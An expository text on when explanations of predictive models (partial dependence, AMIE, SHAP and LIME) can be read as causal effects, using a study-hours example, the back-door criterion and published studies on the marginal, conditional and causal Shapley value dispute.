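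Assigning students by coin toss makes the groups comparable only at the start. The school must also assume that students do as asked, that few drop out, and that one student's extra hour doesn't affect another's score. With 100 students in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.66 marks, so the trial could easily miss an effect of 1 mark by chance. The result applies only to the extra hour the school asked for, and only at this school.

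In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control varies the cause almost at random, as the roommates' video games did at Berea College. Suppose random assignment to a noisy dormitory reduces study by half an hour and exam scores by half a mark. Dividing the second number by the first gives an effect of 1 mark per hour. This is correct only if the noise affects scores solely through study time. If it also disturbs sleep, and this lowers scores by another quarter of a mark, the calculation wrongly gives 1.5. If the effect of study varies between students, the result mainly describes those whose study time responds to noise.

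A published scoring rule can serve as a natural experiment. If a college doubles the weight of references, and references improve but exam scores don't, this suggests that better references don't raise exam scores. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) uses people's responses to scoring rules to discover which inputs affect the outcome. According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), other researchers have used successive published rules much as economists use random roommate assignments, though only for numerical outcomes.

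Without an experiment of either kind, an analyst can adjust for confounders by comparing students who are alike in those confounders. Among equally motivated students, those who study an hour more score 1 mark more, which is the action effect. Interpreting the difference this way requires consistency and two further assumptions, exchangeability and positivity. Exchangeability means that, among students who are alike in the adjusted variables, hours of study are unrelated to any other influence on the score that isn't a result of studying. Positivity means that, at every level of motivation, some students study more hours and others fewer.

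Small departures from the right set of variables can matter a lot:

| Variables held equal in the comparison | Estimated effect of an hour |
|---|---|
| None | +2.5 |
| A questionnaire that measures motivation with noise of variance 1 | +2 |
| Motivation | +1 |
| Motivation and the teacher's reference | +0.17 |
| Motivation and mastery | −1 |

Adjusting for the questionnaire removes only part of the confounding. Adjusting for the reference removes most of the effect of studying, because students with the same reference have nearly the same exam score however long they studied. As in the comparison of the four models, accuracy doesn't help us choose which variables to adjust for. The back-door criterion is a rule that uses a causal graph to identify a set of variables sufficient to remove the confounding.

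Doctors face the same difficulty when they use a risk model to choose a treatment. In *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) warn that entering a treatment into an ordinary prediction model will "rarely, if ever" give the right risk. They screened about 5,000 papers and found 13 with methods that address the problem. Ten estimated both the prediction and the treatment's effect from observational data. Most of the others combined a prediction model with an effect estimated in trials, which requires assuming that the effect carries over to the model's patients.

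In the study-hours example, the model with hours alone predicts 3.75 for a student with X = 1.5. Entering 2.5 hours instead gives 6.25. Adding the 1-mark effect from the trial to the original prediction gives 4.75, which is the correct average for such students if each studies an hour longer.

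## When an input effect equals an action effect

Of the four models in the study-hours example, only the one with hours and motivation has an input effect equal to the action effect, +1. The two effects agree because the formula for partial dependence is identical to the back-door adjustment formula, as Zhao and Hastie noticed. Pearl published the back-door formula in 1993 as a way to calculate the effects of actions without an experiment.

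### The back-door criterion

With motivation as the only other input, Pearl's formula is

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | X = x, Z = z] × P(Z = z),

where the sum runs over all levels z of motivation. To apply it, we find the average score of students who study x hours at each level of motivation, and then average these scores, weighting each level by its share of all students. Partial dependence is the same average with the prediction f(x, z) in place of E[Y | X = x, Z = z]. A good model approximates that conditional average, so the two results nearly agree.

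An action effect and a co-occurrence differ in how they weight each level of motivation. The action effect weights each level by its share of all students, which gives x, while the co-occurrence weights it by its share of the students who study x hours, which gives 2.5x.

The formula is valid only if the other inputs satisfy the back-door criterion. If C is the set of all inputs other than X, the criterion requires that

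- no variable in C is an effect of X, whether direct or indirect, and
- C blocks every back-door path between X and Y.

A back-door path is a route from X to Y that starts with an arrow pointing into X and may then follow arrows in either direction. C blocks the path if C contains a variable on it that isn't a collider there. A path with a collider is already blocked, unless C contains the collider or one of its effects.

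The only back-door path in the study-hours graph is X ← Z → Y, so the four models compare as follows:

| Other inputs | Contain an effect of hours? | Block the back-door path? | Partial dependence | Average score if everyone studies x hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 2.5x | x |
| M | Yes | No | 0.5x | x |
| Z | No | Yes | x | x |
| M, Z | Yes | Yes | −x | x |

Adding mastery to the model with hours and motivation breaks the rule against including effects of X, because studying for more hours increases mastery. The partial dependence on hours then leaves out the effect of what students learn by studying.

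A model that fails the criterion can still give the right answer. If we add the library log to the model with hours and motivation, the new model fails the criterion because the log is an effect of hours. But the log's coefficient is zero, so the partial dependence on hours is still x.

Adding a confounder to the inputs can also open a blocked path. One of Zhao and Hastie's graphs has this structure, which we can illustrate with a revision course. The course affects both hours of study and scores, so the analyst includes attendance as an input. Pressure from parents makes students attend the course and study longer, and interest in the subject makes them attend and score higher, so attendance is a collider. Among students who attend, those whose parents don't push them tend to be more interested. Including attendance opens the path hours ← pressure → attendance ← interest → score, and the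 analyst must also include pressure or interest to block it.

In *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, Dassen tested this in simulations by training random forests on 100 to 10,000 cases with three levels of noise and comparing their partial dependence curves with the true result of setting X. When the other input was a confounder, the curves matched the truth fairly well, except at extreme values of X, where they were too flat. When X affected Y only through the other input, the true curve rose, but the partial dependence curves were much flatter, and in four of the nine settings they sloped downwards.

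### Zhao and Hastie's requirements

Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal interpretation. The model must predict well, so that it is close to the process that produced the outcome. The analyst must also know enough about the causal structure to justify the back-door criterion, and have a tool such as partial dependence or individual curves to display the result. The causal structure is the hardest of these to obtain, because testing the model's predictive accuracy cannot reveal it.

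Zhao and Hastie's main example uses data on 506 areas in and around Boston, which Harrison and Rubinfeld collected in the 1970s to find out how much people would pay for clean air. The input of interest is the concentration of nitrogen oxides, and the outcome is the median value of owner-occupied homes. The other inputs include crime, the number of rooms, the age of the houses and the distance to the city centre. Zhao and Hastie trained a random forest, a gradient boosting machine and a BART model. In all three, the predicted price hardly changed as pollution rose until the concentration reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where the price dropped. Harrison and Rubinfeld had assumed a smooth relationship.

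To interpret this curve as the effect of pollution on prices, one must assume that pollution affects none of the other inputs and that these inputs block every back-door path. Zhao and Hastie find the first assumption quite reasonable, but acknowledge that it rests on their "subjective judgment". But the inputs include the percentage of lower-class residents, which is a mediator if dirty air drives richer people away. The data cannot show whether the inputs capture all common causes of pollution and prices, and Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from a confounder they missed. The agreement among the models doesn't settle this, since all three learned from the same data. All three also combine decision trees, whose predictions change in steps, so they may exaggerate how sharp the drop is.

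The order of events can make it easier to defend the requirement that the other inputs not be effects of X. Zhao and Hastie also analysed 39,797 articles from the news site Mashable, using 58 inputs to predict the number of shares. Editors usually settle a headline's tone late in the work on an article, so the tone is unlikely to affect the other inputs. Articles with emotionally extreme headlines had up to 30 per cent more shares, but the partial dependence curve for headline tone varied by no more than 10 per cent. The timing does not rule out an unmeasured confounder, such as how dramatic the reported event was.

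If the inputs do include mediators, an input effect can at best show a direct effect, which may have the opposite sign to the total effect. Zhao and Hastie found a possible case of this in the Boston data. Homes far from the city's employment centres were worth more on average. But with all the other inputs fixed, the forest's predicted price fell with distance, mostly within the areas closest to the centres. A plausible reason is that people like to live near their work but dislike the crime that is more common there. As with study hours, someone who read only the input effect would get the direction of the total effect wrong. (The average difference in price is itself a total effect only if distance and price have no common cause.)

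### The Table 2 fallacy

The back-door criterion applies to one input at a time. A set of inputs that is right to adjust for when estimating the effect of hours can be wrong for motivation, because hours and motivation have different places in the graph. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, a review, attributes the mistake that Westreich and Greenland named in *The Table 2 Fallacy* (2013) to this problem. A single model applies the same adjustment to each variable, even though some of the other variables may be confounders for that variable and some may be mediators or colliders.

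In the study-hours example, each input needs a different model:

| Variable | Total effect on the score | Smallest model that gives it | Coefficient in the three-input model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | +4 | Motivation alone | +3 |
| Hours | +1 | Hours and motivation | −1 |
| Mastery | +2 | Mastery and hours | +2 |

None of the models in the example gives all three total effects. Neither do partial dependence curves, which analysts often print side by side for every input.

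A control variable can remove confounding even if its own coefficient has no causal meaning. Suppose motivation affects hours only through a study club, and let Q measure how much a student takes part, with Q = Z + noise and X = Q + noise. The other equations stay the same, and the school records Q but not motivation. Including Q blocks the path X ← Q ← Z → Y, and the best model is X + 1.5Q. The coefficient of hours is the correct total effect, +1. The coefficient of Q equals neither the club's direct effect on the score, which is zero, nor its total effect, which is +1 through the extra hour of study. The 1.5 reflects the motivation of students who take part in the club.

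Keele, Stevenson and Elwert (2019), in *The causal interpretation of estimated associations in regression models*, discuss this problem in political science. Methods such as matching, which pairs cases that are alike in the control variables, give an estimate only for the cause under study. Regression gives a coefficient for every variable, which tempts researchers to interpret them all. If a control's coefficient has the expected sign, researchers often treat this as new evidence that the control has an effect and that the model is sound. Keele and colleagues argue that researchers should not interpret the coefficients of control variables at all. This is good default advice, but a control's coefficient can be a correct total effect, as the coefficient of mastery is in the three-input model. Anyone who wants to interpret a second coefficient should make a separate case for it, which will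 also depend on assumptions that researchers cannot test with the data.

An analyst who knows the causal graph can get more out of one dataset by fitting a separate model for each variable, using only its direct causes as inputs, and then passing a change along the graph's arrows. In the study-hours example, this method gives an effect of −1 + 2 = +1 for an extra hour. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) recommends this method for business decisions.

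The other way is to ask only for direct effects. *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a predictive model can give the controlled direct effect of every input if the inputs include all direct causes of the outcome and nothing that the outcome affects. The three-input model meets these conditions, and its coefficients −1, +2 and +3 are the three direct effects. The analyst doesn't need to know how the inputs affect one another.

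### A theorem about direct causes

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use the same idea to identify direct causes. For an input that is either 0 or 1, they define the average model intervention effect (AMIE) as

AMIE = average over all cases of [f(1, others) − f(0, others)].

This is the difference between two points on the partial dependence curve. Their theorem is that an input has a non-zero AMIE if and only if it is a direct cause of the outcome. It assumes that

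- there are no unobserved variables,
- no input is an effect of the outcome,
- the model gives the conditional probabilities of the outcome exactly, and
- the data are faithful to the causal graph, meaning that variables are independent in the data only where the graph implies it.

An analyst who accepts these assumptions needs to know only that each input comes before the outcome, not the whole graph. For example, biologists may know that gene activity affects the amount of a protein without knowing how the genes affect one another.

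The theorem gives the right result for study hours, which are a direct cause of the score and have a nonzero average input effect (−1) in the three-input model. But Cheng and colleagues note that the AMIE is an average controlled direct effect, so a student can't use it to decide whether to study more. The total effect is +1. Suppose instead that studying caused no tiredness. The best model would then be 2M + 3Z, and the input effect of hours would be zero, as it should be for an indirect cause. Yet an extra hour would now raise the score by 2 marks, so a zero input effect doesn't mean that acting on the variable has no effect.

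The inputs must also exclude effects of the outcome. If the analyst adds the teacher's reference W, the best model becomes −0.5X + M + 1.5Z + 0.5W. W then has a non-zero input effect, although it has no influence on the exam.

#### Can opposite effects cancel?

Since the AMIE is an average, positive and negative effects can cancel, as they can in a partial dependence curve. Suppose students study either long or short hours and either pass or fail. Half of them study long hours, and 80 per cent of these master the material, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Their chances of passing are:

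| | Short hours | Long hours | Effect of entering long hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who mastered the material | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Students who did not | 60% | 40% | −20 points |

Half of all students have mastered the material, so the AMIE of long hours is zero, even though hours directly affect every student's chance of passing. If there are no other variables, this example meets all the assumptions of the theorem. It is also faithful, because every pair of variables is associated, both overall and when we hold the remaining variable fixed. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption that direct effects do not cancel out. The other half of the theorem still holds because, under its assumptions, an input that isn't a direct cause has no effect on any prediction, so its average effect must be zero.

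In this example, 72 per cent of students with long hours pass, compared with 60 per cent of the others. There is no confounder, so long hours raise the pass rate by 12 points. However, their average input effect is zero. Exact cancellation is rare, but partial cancellation can make an effect too small to detect.

#### Hidden causes and imperfect models

Cheng and colleagues also consider unobserved direct causes. If such a cause has an observed effect, they call that effect a proxy and accept it as a substitute. In a model without true hours, the library log is a proxy. Its nonzero coefficient correctly suggests that something related to time in the library matters, but a student who left her card in the building overnight would gain nothing. If a hidden cause has neither an observed cause nor an observed effect, Cheng and colleagues consider a causal interpretation impossible.

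The researchers tested the theorem on data from random graphs with 40 to 80 variables. The agreement between true direct causes and inputs with a non-zero AMIE was close to 100 per cent when the models could use every variable. It fell to between 69 and 86 per cent when two to six direct causes were hidden and had no observed substitute. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper's formula for agreement can never give less than 100 per cent. If the researchers instead computed the share of direct causes they found, the figures do not count inputs wrongly identified as direct causes.

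Another of their tests shows that input effects can mislead when the model is not exact. They used a simulated insurance dataset in which the direct causes of a car's repair cost are the damage, the car's value and theft. A logistic regression and a random forest both predicted the cost category with 98.6 per cent accuracy. In the forest, a severe accident had an AMIE of 0.17, about two thirds of the figure for severe damage, even though it is not a direct cause. In the logistic regression, its AMIE was only 0.015. An analyst with only the forest would probably have concluded that accidents raise the cost directly.

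### Accurate models and faithful explanations

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better explanations alone cannot solve these problems. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world, and an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the model. Neither test checks whether the model works in the same way as the phenomenon, so a scientist who combines the two may think, without enough evidence, that she has learned how the phenomenon works.

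Oh and Jin develop the argument through three increasingly difficult cases. In the easiest, from 2021, DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that detected Covid in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, and the explanations correctly showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The markers predicted the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations had presented the markers and real signs of disease in the same way, and telling them apart required knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from.

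More testing exposed the markers, but it would not expose a misleading clue that is present everywhere. Suppose sick patients lie differently from healthy ones for the X-ray in every hospital researchers can reach. A model that uses posture and a model that uses the disease then make identical predictions on all available data. To distinguish them, someone would have to produce a case that doesn't occur naturally, such as a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture. To choose that case, they would already need a belief about what the disease looks like.

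In the last case, the model agrees with the phenomenon for every possible input and uses no misleading clue. Even so, two models can compute the same function by different internal steps, and at most one of them matches the steps in nature. Both are reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who happens to have the matching model believes something true about nature, but with the other model she would have had equally good grounds for a false belief. Oh and Jin therefore deny that she has knowledge.

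This last case matters more for claims about mechanisms than for action effects. The model X + 3Z gives the correct action effect of hours if motivation is the only confounder, whether a regression or a neural network computes it. But we cannot tell from the model that studying works through mastery and tiredness, because a world in which each hour simply added one mark would give the same function. The action effect also depends on facts about the inputs that are not in the function. If students studied longer because they already knew the material, and learned nothing from the extra hours, the exam score could still follow −x + 2m + 3z, but an extra hour would lower it by 1 mark.

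One reply is to build causal knowledge into the model, so that it can only represent mechanisms consistent with that knowledge. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model can describe the world, but they think the modeller supplied that part of the structure rather than learning it from the explanation. Zhao and Hastie's method fits this account, since it combines an accurate model with a causal graph that comes from elsewhere. One can therefore accept Oh and Jin's conclusion and still use a model to estimate an action effect, as long as one doesn't treat the graph as something the model has established.

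Another reply is that explanations can suggest hypotheses. Oh and Jin agree, but they distinguish claims about how a phenomenon works from claims about how it might work, and argue that even the weaker kind needs outside support. A description of a model becomes a serious hypothesis only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems, or can be tested on the phenomenon itself. This seems slightly too strict for the start of an investigation, when a surprising pattern may be worth a small experiment before any theory supports it, but the disagreement is small because such a pattern would still be testable.

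### How often researchers make the leap, and how often it works

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. SHAP is based on Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions around a single case. In 42.5 per cent of the papers, the researchers treated explanations of the model as facts about the data. The share was 16.1 per cent among the 56 papers in leading journals.

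The review counted claims of association as well as causal claims. A paper qualified if it used SHAP values to describe an input as "associated with" the real outcome. The 42.5 per cent therefore includes researchers who confused input effects with co-occurrences as well as those who confused them with action effects. People and a language model both classified the papers, and the reviewers re-examined their disagreements. The search outside the leading journals stopped after 150 suitable papers, so the sample wasn't random and the figure is only a rough guide to the whole field.

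To find out how often such conclusions would be right, Wang and colleagues simulated datasets from known equations. They varied four properties, each at three levels, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 datasets:

| Property | Levels |
|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 10, 20, 30 |
| Correlation between one pair of inputs | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Squared terms | 0, 5, 10 |
| Products of two inputs | 0, 5, 10 |

Each dataset had 5,000 cases and an outcome of 0 or 1. The researchers trained many kinds of models on 80 per cent of the cases, chose the best one and explained it with SHAP and LIME. They scored the explanations on direction and strength. The direction score is the share of comparisons in which the explanation matches the true equation on whether a change in an input raises or lowers the outcome, so guessing would score about 0.5. The strength score is the correlation between the explanation's ranking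 of the inputs by importance and the true ranking.

On average, both methods did well, and SHAP did better than LIME on direction. But on their worst datasets, SHAP's strength score and LIME's direction score both fell to about 0.5. For LIME, the stated directions were then hardly better than guesses. A researcher with a single real dataset would not know whether the methods had done badly on it.

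More accurate models had better explanations. An increase of five percentage points in accuracy went with an increase of 0.104 in SHAP's direction score. However, accuracy was not enough, because models with similar accuracy can rely on different inputs, which is known as the Rashomon effect. Wang and colleagues compared the ten best models for each dataset, whose accuracies were all within three percentage points of one another. In one dataset with 20 inputs, the same input ranked first in one model and eleventh in another.

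Correlation between inputs worsened the results most. Part of this was unavoidable, because in a third of the datasets two inputs had a correlation of 1. This made them exact copies, so no method could have learned from the data which one affects the outcome. The simulations were otherwise easier than real research, because only one pair of inputs was correlated by design, there was little noise, and the models had access to every cause of the outcome.

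More basically, the direction test concerns only direct effects, because Wang and colleagues find the "true direction" by changing one input in the true equation and holding all the others fixed. In the study-hours example, an explanation that gave hours a negative effect would get a perfect direction score, although studying longer raises the exam score. The good average results show that explanations often recover the direct effects of inputs when nothing is hidden, but they are not evidence that explanations recover total effects.

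Researchers can get some warning of a bad explanation by comparing several accurate models. Across the datasets, the more similarly SHAP ranked the inputs of the ten models, the higher the strength score tended to be, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation for the direction score was only 0.33, so agreement is a much weaker guide to whether an input raises or lowers the outcome. Averaging the ten models' explanations did not solve the problem. The paper's main text reports that averaging improved SHAP's direction score, but the appendix reports a significant decrease.

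Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study by Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that might matter for a restaurant's survival and then applied causal forests, a machine-learning method for estimating treatment effects, to those features. Causal forests still require the researchers to have measured the confounders.

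## The dispute over Shapley values

Shapley values, which SHAP computes or estimates, give each input a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. Researchers disagree about how to compute them, and much of the disagreement arises because researchers want to use them to answer questions at different levels.

### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953 as a way to share a team's earnings. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the amount she adds. Since this amount can depend on who is already there, the rule averages it over all possible joining orders. Suppose Ann earns 6 alone, Bob earns 0 alone, and together they earn 10. Ann adds 6 if she joins first and 10 if she joins second, so her Shapley value is the average, 8, and Bob's is 2.

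To explain a prediction, we treat the inputs as the members and the prediction as the earnings. Let v(S) be the prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known. With two inputs, the credit of the first is

φ₁ = ½ × [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ × [v({1, 2}) − v({2})],

where v(∅) is the average prediction and v({1, 2}) the actual one. Shapley proved that no other rule has all of these properties:

- The credits add up to the total.
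- Members who add the same amount to every group get the same credit.
- A member who never adds anything gets no credit.
- If two games are added together, so are the credits.

Unlike a team, which can work without one of its members, a model can't run with an input missing, so to compute v({1}) an analyst needs a rule for the inputs treated as unknown. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare several such rules and find that the rules give very different credits. They conclude that Shapley's uniqueness result is meaningless for this purpose. The proof still holds for any given v, but it doesn't help the analyst choose v.

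### Three rules and one case

The three main rules all fill in the unknown inputs with many different values and average the predictions. They differ in where the values come from:

- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The values come from cases that share the known values.
- **Marginal:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The values come from all cases, regardless of the known values.
- **Causal:** v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The values are those that would follow if someone set the known inputs in the world.

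These are the averages behind Basu's observational, model-specific and causal interpretations.

Suppose a model has two inputs but uses only the first, so that f = x₁. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and their relationship is a straight line. We want to explain the prediction for the case (1, 1), which is 1. The average prediction is 0, so there is 1 to divide. Once x₁ is known, the prediction is 1 under every rule. The rules can differ only in v({2}), the average prediction when x₂ = 1 is known and x₁ is not:

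| Rule | v({2}) | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal, if X₁ causes X₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, if they only share a cause | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, if X₂ causes X₁ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Under the conditional rule, the first input gets ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0.8) = 0.6, and the second gets ½ × (0.8 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.4. The causal rule gives the same result only if changing X₂ in the world would change X₁.

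In the study-hours example, the rules even disagree about the sign. The three-input model, −x + 2m + 3z, predicts 3.5 for the student with X = 1.5, M = 1 and Z = 1. The average prediction is 0, so each row adds up to 3.5, apart from rounding:

| Rule | Hours | Mastery | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −1.5 | +2 | +3 |
| Conditional | +1.24 | +0.28 | +1.99 |
| Causal | +0.17 | +0.17 | +3.17 |

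In a linear model, an input's marginal credit is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, so the marginal credit of hours is −1 × 1.5 = −1.5. The conditional credit of hours is positive because students who study long hours tend to have more mastery and motivation.

The causal credit of hours is 0.17, but their action effect is larger, since setting everyone's hours to 1.5 would raise the average prediction by 1.5. In three of the six orders, hours join before mastery, so their credit includes what students learn by studying. In the other three, mastery is already fixed, so only the tiredness counts. For a student with average motivation, the credits from the two sets of orders cancel exactly, and hours get a causal credit of zero however long she studies. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that an input with no causal effect on the prediction gets a causal Shapley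 value of zero, but an input with an effect can get zero too.

### The argument for the marginal rule

When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined it with the conditional rule. Conditional averages are hard to estimate, so their software approximated them with marginal ones, as if the inputs were independent. Other researchers then looked for better approximations. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, objected that the marginal average had been the right quantity all along. Their argument has five steps:

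1. The aim is to explain why the model's output for one case differs from its average output. This output is a number computed by a program, not a property of the world.
2. The entries given to the program are causes of its output.
3. The entries are distinct from the real attributes that they record. They normally agree, but someone could enter 2 hours for a student who studied 1.
4. Changing one entry leaves the others alone, because each of them still records its own attribute.
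5. To treat some inputs as known is to set their entries. The remaining entries then vary as they do across all cases, which is the marginal rule.

In symbols, E[Ŷ | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where do() sets entries of X. This requires no causal graph because of the separation in step 3.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, in which marginal credits came closer than conditional ones to the true credits. But they defined the true credit as the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The experiments therefore show how far conditional credits can differ from marginal ones, and don't establish which are right.

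The main objection is to step 1, which assumes that every question is about the model. Duey's loan applicant asks what would happen if she really earned more, and she wants the answer to account for the change in her savings. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, also treat known inputs as set by intervention, but they reject the separation of entries from attributes. They point out that marginal Shapley values can represent only direct effects. A genetic marker that affects a prediction entirely through other inputs would get no credit.

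Heskes and colleagues' main example is a model that predicts bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal rule explains both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Given the assumption that season affects the weather, the causal method attributed the predictions to both season and temperature and explained the two days differently.

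This objection limits the marginal argument but doesn't refute it. The marginal rule suits someone looking for an error in the rental model, who would want to know which entries the model responds to. Finding out how the time of year affects the predictions requires the causal rule, as well as knowledge of how season affects the other inputs.

### Credit for an input that the model ignores

In the two-input case, the conditional rule gives 0.4 to an input that the model doesn't use. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show why this could be harmful. A moving company's model recommends every male applicant and no female applicant. The records also show who is good at lifting, but the model ignores this. The applicants are as follows:

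| Applicants | Share | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Men who lift well | 50% | 1 |
| Men who don't | 40% | 1 |
| Women who lift well | 0% | 0 |
| Women who don't | 10% | 0 |

The average recommendation is 0.9, so the credits for a man who lifts well must add up to 0.1. The marginal rule gives all of it to gender. The conditional rule gives 0.05 to gender and 0.05 to lifting, because every good lifter in the data is a man. An auditor who saw only the conditional credits might think the company cared as much about strength as about gender.

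Sundararajan and Najmi warn of the opposite mistake, in which a model may correctly ignore a protected attribute but still appear to use it. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. Seven of its ten inputs had a coefficient of zero, yet all seven received conditional credit.

Others want inputs that the model ignores to receive credit. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe the view of Adler and colleagues that a variable's information can also reach a model through other variables that predict it. Suppose a lender's model uses postcode but not race, and postcode is closely associated with race. Redlining can then continue without anyone entering an applicant's race. The marginal credit of race is zero, but under the conditional rule race can get credit if the auditor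 adds it to the list of variables.

An experiment in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (2021) supports the auditor's concern. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further to respond less to the entry for sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data. The marginal credit of sex fell to zero, while the conditional credits stayed similar. A company could therefore pass an audit based on marginal credits while treating almost everyone as before.

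Under Shapley's third property, a member who never adds anything to v gets no credit. The property applies to v rather than f, which matters because critics say that the conditional rule violates it. Under that rule, learning that an applicant lifts well raises the expected recommendation from 0.9 to 1, so lifting does add to v. The dispute is about whether it should.

Both sides are right, but about different questions. The marginal rule shows whether the output responds to the entry for race, and the conditional rule shows whether the predictions are associated with race. Neither shows that race affects the predictions through postcode, which is a causal claim. In the two-input case, if x₂ is race and x₁ is postcode, the conditional credit of race is 0.4 whatever the causal graph, but its causal credit is 0.4 only if race affects where people live.

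Conditional credits also depend on which variables the auditor lists. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a copy of an existing variable changes the credits even if the model's predictions stay the same. If we add an exact copy of x₂ to the two-input case, the credit of x₁, the only input the model uses, falls from 0.6 to 0.47. The two ignored variables get 0.27 each, so together they have more credit than x₁.

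Marginal credits depend instead on the comparison group. Merrick and Taly describe a second model, which recommends only men who lift well. Both conditions are equally necessary, but for a man who lifts well, the marginal rule gives 0.05 to gender and 0.45 to lifting, because 90 per cent of applicants are men and only half of all applicants lift well. The model rejects every woman, so the low credit for gender does not mean that it is nearly fair.

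### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither rule is better in general. They recommend the marginal rule for explaining a particular model and the conditional rule for learning about the process that produced the data. They test each recommendation on one case.

In the first case, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time in that order. The predicted log odds of default (a rescaled probability) fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

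This result was almost certain in advance because, in a logistic regression, an input's marginal credit, measured in log odds, is exactly how much the prediction falls when someone sets that input to its average. The test also changed entries without letting the other inputs respond, so although it shows that the marginal rule identifies the entries that matter to the model, it does not show what a real applicant should do.

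In the second case, from biology, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They chose 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that gives many inputs a weight of zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their credit, once using conditional Shapley values and once using marginal ones. They found more of the 40 genes with either ranking than they would have with a random list, and more with the conditional ranking than with the marginal one.

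The difference arises because the lasso tends to use only a few of several closely correlated genes, and it may leave out one that affects the response. The conditional rule gives some credit to the omitted gene, but also to correlated genes that have no effect. A high rank is therefore a reason to test a gene but is not evidence that the gene affects the response.

Changing the model had a similar benefit. An elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated inputs, found about as many true genes with the marginal rule as the lasso did with the conditional rule. The elastic net took seconds to train, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. The choice of rule therefore matters less if the model spreads weight across correlated inputs.

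"True to the data" in this sense means true to the associations in the data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues show this with a random forest that predicts whether people have used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of inputs and used Shapley's rule to divide the gains in accuracy among the inputs. Each input's share agreed with its average conditional credit in the original forest. Conditional credits therefore show which inputs help to predict the outcome, so they describe co-occurrence.

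### Impossible inputs

The marginal rule keeps the known values of one case and takes the rest from another, so, like permutation importance, it can create impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, a husband who has never married. Critics call such inputs "off-manifold", the manifold being the region of realistic combinations. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes that if a model isn't defined for an impossible combination, the marginal credit is undefined too.

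Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues tested how much harm this does. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 inputs each. In 99 per cent of the cases, all inputs were noisy readings of the same hidden value. The other 1 per cent were outliers, in which the first five inputs were readings of the opposite value. A detector classified every case correctly, and a correct explanation of an outlier would give the five largest credits to the first five inputs. The marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds when there was the most noise. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

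The marginal calculation fails here because it creates its own outliers. When it combines half of a normal case with half of another that has the opposite hidden value, the detector treats the result as abnormal. The task favours the conditional rule, since an outlier in this dataset is a case that breaks the usual relationships. But spotting such cases is a common use of machine learning, and the marginal credits were a poor guide to what made them unusual.

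Someone can also exploit the problem to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on realistic cases but behave differently on the unrealistic ones generated by KernelSHAP, SHAP's general-purpose method. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

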